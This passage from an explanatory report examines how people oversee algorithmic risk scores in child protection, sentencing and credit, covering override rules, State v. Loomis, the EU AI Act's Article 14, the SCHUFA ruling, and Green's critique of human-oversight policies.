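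| Staff give up half of their bad overrides and a fifth of their good ones | 352 | 280 | 72 fewer |

Halving the number of overrides prevents 280 new errors but leaves 220 of the score's errors uncorrected. The agency makes 60 fewer errors overall, but 220 people lose the protection an override would have given them. Most of the lost corrections would have come from the weaker staff, who are right less often but make many more overrides in total.

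The result depends on whom the rule deters. If it deters careful people, who worry more about arguing with a supervisor, but not confident people, the agency makes more errors than it would without the rule. If each person handles 100 cases a year, everyone already overrides the score in only 10% of them, so a cap like Virginia's would have no effect. Where it did apply, it would restrict only the people who override most often, whether or not they were good at it.

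In the example, letting only skilled staff override the tool works because the agency knows who they are. Real courts would struggle to identify their skilled judges, since the better judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode the tool about as often as the others.

The policy in the last row would be the most attractive, because staff keep most of their good overrides and it doesn't require ranking them. It works only if requiring a reason deters bad overrides more than good ones. Kentucky's requirement is unlikely to have that effect, because judges could satisfy it with two words. A court could instead ask judges to name a fact the tool had not already counted. That would discourage them from counting a criminal record twice and still let them mention a new job, but none of the studies here has tested it.

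An agency can also make only one kind of override harder, as Allegheny did by requiring a supervisor's approval to close a flagged report. RAND's results would support a similar requirement for judges who want to detain someone the tool recommends releasing, but not for judges who want to release someone it recommends detaining.

All these figures hold only if the score keeps working as well as it did when the agency wrote the rule. During Allegheny's software fault, a strong penalty for departing from the displayed score would have discouraged screeners from investigating dangerous families whose scores were too low. An agency that judges overrides only by their average accuracy in normal years will undervalue the protection they provide when the score fails.

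### What the law requires of the person reviewing a score

American and European law both rely on human review, but their requirements differ. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had seen his high COMPAS scores, argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that using a secret formula violated his right to due process. The court allowed judges to consider the scores but not to let them determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must also explain what other factors support the sentence.

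The court also required the scores to come with written warnings to the judge, including that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about racial bias. When Vaccaro and Waldo gave volunteers a warning modelled on the one about racial bias, it made no significant difference to their predictions.

It is hard to check whether a judge has obeyed the main rule. The judge who sentenced Loomis said the sentence would have been the same without the scores. That may have been true, but the anchoring experiments suggest that people are often influenced by numbers they would dismiss. A judge can also nearly always find other reasons for a sentence, because the criminal record that raises the score is itself a reason.

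Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act puts more of the burden on developers, who must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include most of those that score individuals' creditworthiness. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. It sets no standard for how many errors they should catch.

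The Act became law in 2024 and originally applied these requirements from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, so the date is worth checking in the Act's current text. The Act may not cover some lenders' tools. The German banks that Züger and colleagues studied used rules written by managers instead of machine learning, and the Act's definition of AI excludes some systems of that kind.

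An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts important decisions "based solely on automated processing". For years a company could argue that the restriction didn't apply if an employee made the final decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited that argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and the bureau would not tell her how it had weighed her data.

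SCHUFA said it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused applicants with low scores. If only the bank's final step counted as the decision, the applicant would have had to ask the bank for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

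A bureau in that position may make such decisions only if an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In some of these cases, the person also has the right to request human intervention and contest the decision. Züger and colleagues conclude more broadly that a process still counts as automated if someone merely accepts a system's recommendation.

The ruling makes a legal question depend on how people respond to a score, but the court set no percentage for "draws strongly". How often staff follow the score would be a poor test by itself, since a bank might have refused most of the same applicants without it. A company could also encourage a few pointless overrides to make its staff look independent.

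### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2022), who also ran the crowdworker experiments with Chen, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and tool manuals from around the world that tell people to oversee government algorithms. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, he argues that most of these rules wrongly assume people can do what the rules ask, and that most research shows they can't do it reliably.

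Second, he argues that the rules can do harm even when everybody obeys them. A government that would hesitate to let a flawed tool make decisions may adopt it once a person has the final say. If that person can't catch the flaws, the public gets the tool's errors along with a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the worker who approved the decision.

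Green wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would review the justification before the agency could use the tool. He doesn't propose removing people from the process, but he argues that adding a human reviewer should not make an algorithm acceptable if it is untrustworthy or violates basic rights.

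The best evidence against Green's doubts about human oversight comes from child protection, where workers have sometimes caught a score's errors. Allegheny's screeners still investigated most of the highest-risk families whose scores were wrongly low, and Colorado's teams seem to have done at least as well as the score alone would have. These workers could read the family's records and knew about the new allegation. Green's conclusion looks too general, because people's ability to oversee a tool depends on what information they have that the tool lacks.

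But Allegheny also supports part of his argument. The fault lasted two and a half years, and the screeners may have helped to hide it by making sensible decisions despite it, which may have prevented harm to children that would have prompted an investigation of the tool.

Green's review before adoption might not have found the fault either, because a sound design can still fail when software looks up the wrong records. A routine check of the scores would have found it. Only 22% of the displayed scores were exactly right, so looking up the records again and recalculating the scores for five randomly chosen reports would have had a more than 99.9% chance of revealing at least one mismatch. A few mismatches would have been harmless, because case details sometimes changed after the call, but such changes could hardly have explained so many.
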